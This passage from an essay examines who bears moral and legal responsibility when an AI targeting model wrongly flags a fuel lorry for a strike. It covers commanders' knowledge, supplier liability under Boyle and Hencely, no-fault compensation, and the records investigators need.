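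Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more detailed reply in 2018. They tried to say what "meaningful human control" consists of, and arrived at two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the moral reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use can understand what it is able to do, and can also understand that others may rightly blame her for its effects.

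*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) draws on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action if it came from a mechanism that is the person's own and responds to reasons.

A model that identifies launchers by their tyre tracks fails the tracking condition, because the tracks have nothing to do with whether a vehicle is a lawful target. Even with a record of every keystroke, a force fails the tracing condition if its programmers and officers each understand only their own field and nobody understands enough about both the model and the war.

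Filler argues that the control a commander exercises before a strike can be enough to keep her responsible for it. She decides which kinds of target a system may engage and within what limits. If the system stays within those limits, she has delegated only the execution and remains responsible, however fast it acts. Filler attributes any accountability gap to an institution's deliberate or negligent choice, not to anything inherent in AI. He also thinks a commander may be wrong to refuse an AI system that could have spared civilians.

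Filler argues that a commander who can't explain when a system is reliable hasn't earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. This demanding condition makes his position more plausible, because commanders have little control over a system if they set its limits without understanding it. But his argument is more convincing about who must answer for a strike than about who deserves blame for it. Even if everyone was careful, Filler would say that the commander carries a "moral remainder", a burden left by justified harm. The commander may well feel that burden, but it isn't a reason to punish her.

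### Three commanders and one fuel lorry

The replies differ most in how they treat a commander's knowledge. In a hypothetical case, three officers each approve the strike on the fuel lorry, using version 3.2 of the model.

Colonel Adams knew about the problem. The model's card listed this make of lorry as a source of false flags, and her staff had told her that half the recent flags in the district were such lorries. She approved the strike even though a drone could have taken another look within an hour and nothing suggested that a launcher was about to fire. She is to blame on any of the three replies, and she probably broke her duty to verify the target. A conviction at the ICC would still be doubtful, because she knew only that there was a 50% risk that the vehicle was a lorry. A charge of dereliction of duty would be much easier to prove.

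Testers had found the error with lorries, but an official in the programme office left it off the card. When Colonel Brook asked about known failures, he was told "none so far". He accepted the general risk that any model makes mistakes, but not the risk of this particular error. Under the tracing condition, responsibility falls on the official rather than Brook, because the official knew about the error and could understand what leaving it out might do. Under Filler's principle that responsibility follows authority, Brook would still have to answer for the strike. He should explain it, but it would be unfair to punish him for what someone else concealed. If he had never asked about failures or never read the card, he would deserve some of the blame.

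Colonel Clarke used a version whose approval had expired ten days earlier. She knew this, but her sector was under rocket attack and nobody had signed the renewal. She may face discipline for breaking the rule. Her blame for the deaths depends on what the renewal would have changed. Suppose an aid agency had just brought 40 lorries of this make into the district, and a new local trial would have shown the model flagging them. Then the missing renewal contributed to the deaths, and the official who let the approval lapse shares the blame with Clarke. If the renewal would only have repeated the old tests, the same strike would have happened with a valid approval.

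Clarke's case is a problem for the view that control before a strike is enough. The force controlled the model partly through an approval that had expired. Clarke had to compensate by narrowing the area or checking each flag, and she did neither. An expired approval doesn't make an attack unlawful under Article 57, but it is a good reason to look for other things that nobody had checked.

### Suing the supplier

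If the model's maker also knew about the lorries, the families or an injured soldier might want to sue it. In the United States, suppliers of military equipment have a special defence. The Supreme Court established it in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), after a Marine helicopter pilot drowned in a crash during a training exercise. His father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, though the government's contract required a hatch that did. The court held that state law on design defects gives way if the supplier can show three things:

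1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew of and the United States did not.

The defence exists because the government can't be sued for its choice of military designs, and a supplier that merely carried out that choice shouldn't be liable for it. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes the supplier's immunity as derived from the government's. Specifications and conformity matter because they show that a government officer considered the feature. Without the duty to warn, a supplier could lower its risk of liability by keeping quiet about a danger.

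The defence has protected makers of complicated machines. A trial court accepted it from Boeing, Bell Helicopter and Eaton Aerospace after an Osprey aircraft crash killed two soldiers, according to an appeals court opinion on FindLaw. But an officer can study and approve the drawings of an Osprey, whereas nobody can draw the part of a neural network that makes it confuse a fuel lorry with a launcher.

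The Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) repeats an example from *Boyle* that fits AI better than the helicopter does. The government orders an air conditioner and specifies its cooling capacity but not its design. If state law requires a certain safety feature, the manufacturer can add it and still fulfil the contract, so it has no defence if it leaves the feature out. A contract that demands a 95% detection rate and no more than 1% false alarms looks much like that order, because the government specified the system's performance but didn't choose to have it mistake fuel lorries for launchers.

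A supplier could reply that officials approved the exact version after seeing its test results. That argument is strong if the results showed the error with lorries and the officials knowingly accepted it, but weak if they saw only the averages. Suppliers therefore have reason to want detailed specifications and to show officials their model's worst results. The Pentagon's preference for software that is "never done" works against detailed specifications, because a contract that allows constant change will often be vague about what the software must do.

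### Updates and the duty to warn

*Boyle* concerned a helicopter that left the factory with its hatch fitted, whereas a model can change many times after delivery. Suppose officials approve version 3.2 in May. In June another customer tells the supplier about the error with fuel lorries. In July the supplier installs version 3.3, which fixes that error but sometimes flags a type of bus.

If version 3.3 destroys a bus, the approval of version 3.2 does little to help the supplier. The supplier would have to show that officials also approved version 3.3, or that the specifications covered both versions and version 3.3 still met them. A supplier that installs updates without asking officials is probably giving up much of its protection.

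If version 3.2 destroys a lorry in late June, the difficult issue is whether the supplier should have warned the government, because the three conditions don't state when it must have known of the danger. The supplier did nothing wrong in May if only its knowledge at delivery counts, but if its knowledge at the time of the strike counts, it had weeks to give a warning. The later date seems fairer for a company that still has access to its product and is paid to maintain it, but *Boyle* doesn't settle the matter, and state laws on warnings after a sale vary in strictness.

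The duty covers only dangers the supplier knows about, so a supplier that never looks for errors has nothing to report. The contract therefore has to require the supplier to test. The supplier must warn "the United States", which need not mean the commander. If the supplier had told the programme office about the lorries, it would have met this condition even though Colonel Brook never heard, and the fault would lie with the government.

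Courts may soon say more about what developers owe the public outside military contracts. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The state cites incidents including July's cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

### Immunity for combat activities

The Federal Tort Claims Act allows people to sue the American government for some wrongs, but excludes claims arising from the military's combat activities in wartime. Several appeals courts had extended much of this protection to contractors. In April 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed the contractors' protection in *Hencely*, by six votes to three.

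In 2016, a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor, built a bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan and killed five people. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible because the company had let the operative borrow tools he didn't need and walk around without the escort that base rules required. Winston Hencely, a soldier disabled by the explosion, sued Fluor. The Supreme Court ruled that federal law doesn't block such a suit when the military neither ordered nor authorised what the contractor did.

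Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* notes that injured people may now have more success suing a company if they can show that it departed from what the government wanted. An AI supplier would do so by installing an unapproved version of its software in a targeting system, whereas a supplier that lowered the alert threshold on a headquarters' orders would be carrying out the military's decision.

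The boundary between authorized and unauthorized conduct may be hard to find in practice. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Refuses to Extend ‘Battlefield Preemption’ Defense to Conduct the Government Never Authorized* says Fluor may argue that the Army tacitly approved some of its conduct, since the Army cleared the bomber for work despite knowing of his past links with the Taliban. An AI supplier could similarly argue that officers tacitly approved an error if they knew about it for months and didn't complain.

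The court also distinguished contracts to supply equipment, as in *Boyle*, from contracts to perform services, as in *Hencely*. An AI subscription combines the two, because the supplier delivers a model and then keeps running and changing it. Judges will have to decide which precedent fits, and may treat the model as equipment and its maintenance as a service.

Hencely was an American soldier suing under South Carolina law. The families in the lorry case would face more obstacles, such as persuading an American court to hear the claim and establishing which country's law applies. Evidence would be another problem. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor … Are Not Preempted* (2026), the dissenting judges worried that these suits would expose sensitive combat documents and take service members from their duties. The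 Service adds that Congress could restore wider immunity by statute, as it has done for contractors who test atomic weapons, or narrow the protection further.

### Compensation without proof of fault

The families could therefore lose their claims against the commander, the state and the supplier, even though nobody disputes that the strike killed their relatives. Some lawyers propose that the state pay compensation without proof that anyone was at fault. In 2016 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed that international law recognise "war torts", serious violations by autonomous weapons for which a state would be liable even if no individual had committed a crime. A full no-fault scheme would also cover mistakes that happen even though everyone took care and broke no rule.

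States have accepted such a duty elsewhere. Under a 1972 convention, a country pays for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, whether or not it was careless. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had claimed.

The United States already makes condolence payments after some strikes, but it chooses when to make them and admits no legal duty. After the Kunduz strike, it offered about $6,000 for each person killed. If a force carried out 2,000 strikes and 1% of them hit the wrong target, killing five people each time, 100 people would die. Payments at the Kunduz rate would total $600,000, less than the price of one Tomahawk missile. At $500,000 per death, they would total $50 million, and the force would have a financial reason to pay for more reviewers or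 better tests.

Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could discourage people from using AI agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. This concern is reasonable for a small firm but weak for a state, which can pay claims from its defence budget. A more serious objection is that a government might treat the payments as a licence and stop investigating. Payment should therefore not end an inquiry or protect anyone from prosecution. Claims would also be hard to verify in enemy territory, and the states that strike most often have the least reason to agree to the scheme.

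### What investigators need to know

No-fault compensation would still require proof of the strike and of who it killed. Investigators need much more evidence to assign blame, and they can't reconstruct most of it if nobody saved it.

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Model version, alert threshold and standing instructions | Whether anyone had approved this set-up, and how to run it again |
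| Inputs, with their times and sources | Whether the images were old, blurred or altered by the enemy |
| The screen as the user saw it | Which warnings, dates and alternatives the software displayed |
| Time taken, and what each person opened | How long the reviewers had, and whether they looked at the evidence |
| Who approved, in what role and with what authority | Who could have refused |
| The warnings in force that day, and who had received them | Who knew about the fuel lorries |

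The last record is easy to forget, but it is the only one that distinguishes Adams from Brook. Müller and colleagues point out that one person can be a developer, an integrator and a user of the same system, so a job title doesn't show what that person was doing that day.

With these records, investigators can rerun the same version of the model on the saved images. If it again gives the lorry 0.94, the model behaved as usual, and they should look at its training, its tests and the card. If it gives a very different score, somebody may have changed the version or a setting, or the saved inputs may be incomplete. Investigators need to run a language model many times to make this comparison. They can also show the images to other officers without mentioning the outcome, to learn whether a careful reviewer would have noticed the lorry.

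Investigators can't determine who is to blame from a system's records alone, even if they are complete. Filler separates traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which means that a person must answer for the result. The logs for two officers might both show a score of 0.94, 22 seconds of review and an approval, even though one officer had rockets landing around her and no other sensor available, while the other had an hour to spare and a drone overhead. To judge each officer's responsibility, investigators have to find out what else she could have done, what she knew, and whether she had a good reason for not waiting.

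A log also shows only some of the decisions behind a strike. It shows which officer pressed "approve", but not which official shortened the tests or halved the number of reviewers. Filler warns that senior leaders can shift accountability to lower ranks by claiming that they lacked knowledge or control. He wants forces to record who accepted each risk, design trade-off and shortcut, as well as who authorised the strike. Maven's logs might show who approved the coordinates in Minab, but investigators would need other documents, and the power to question senior officials, to learn why the 2019 note never reached the main database and who decided to leave the civilian-harm team out of the planning.
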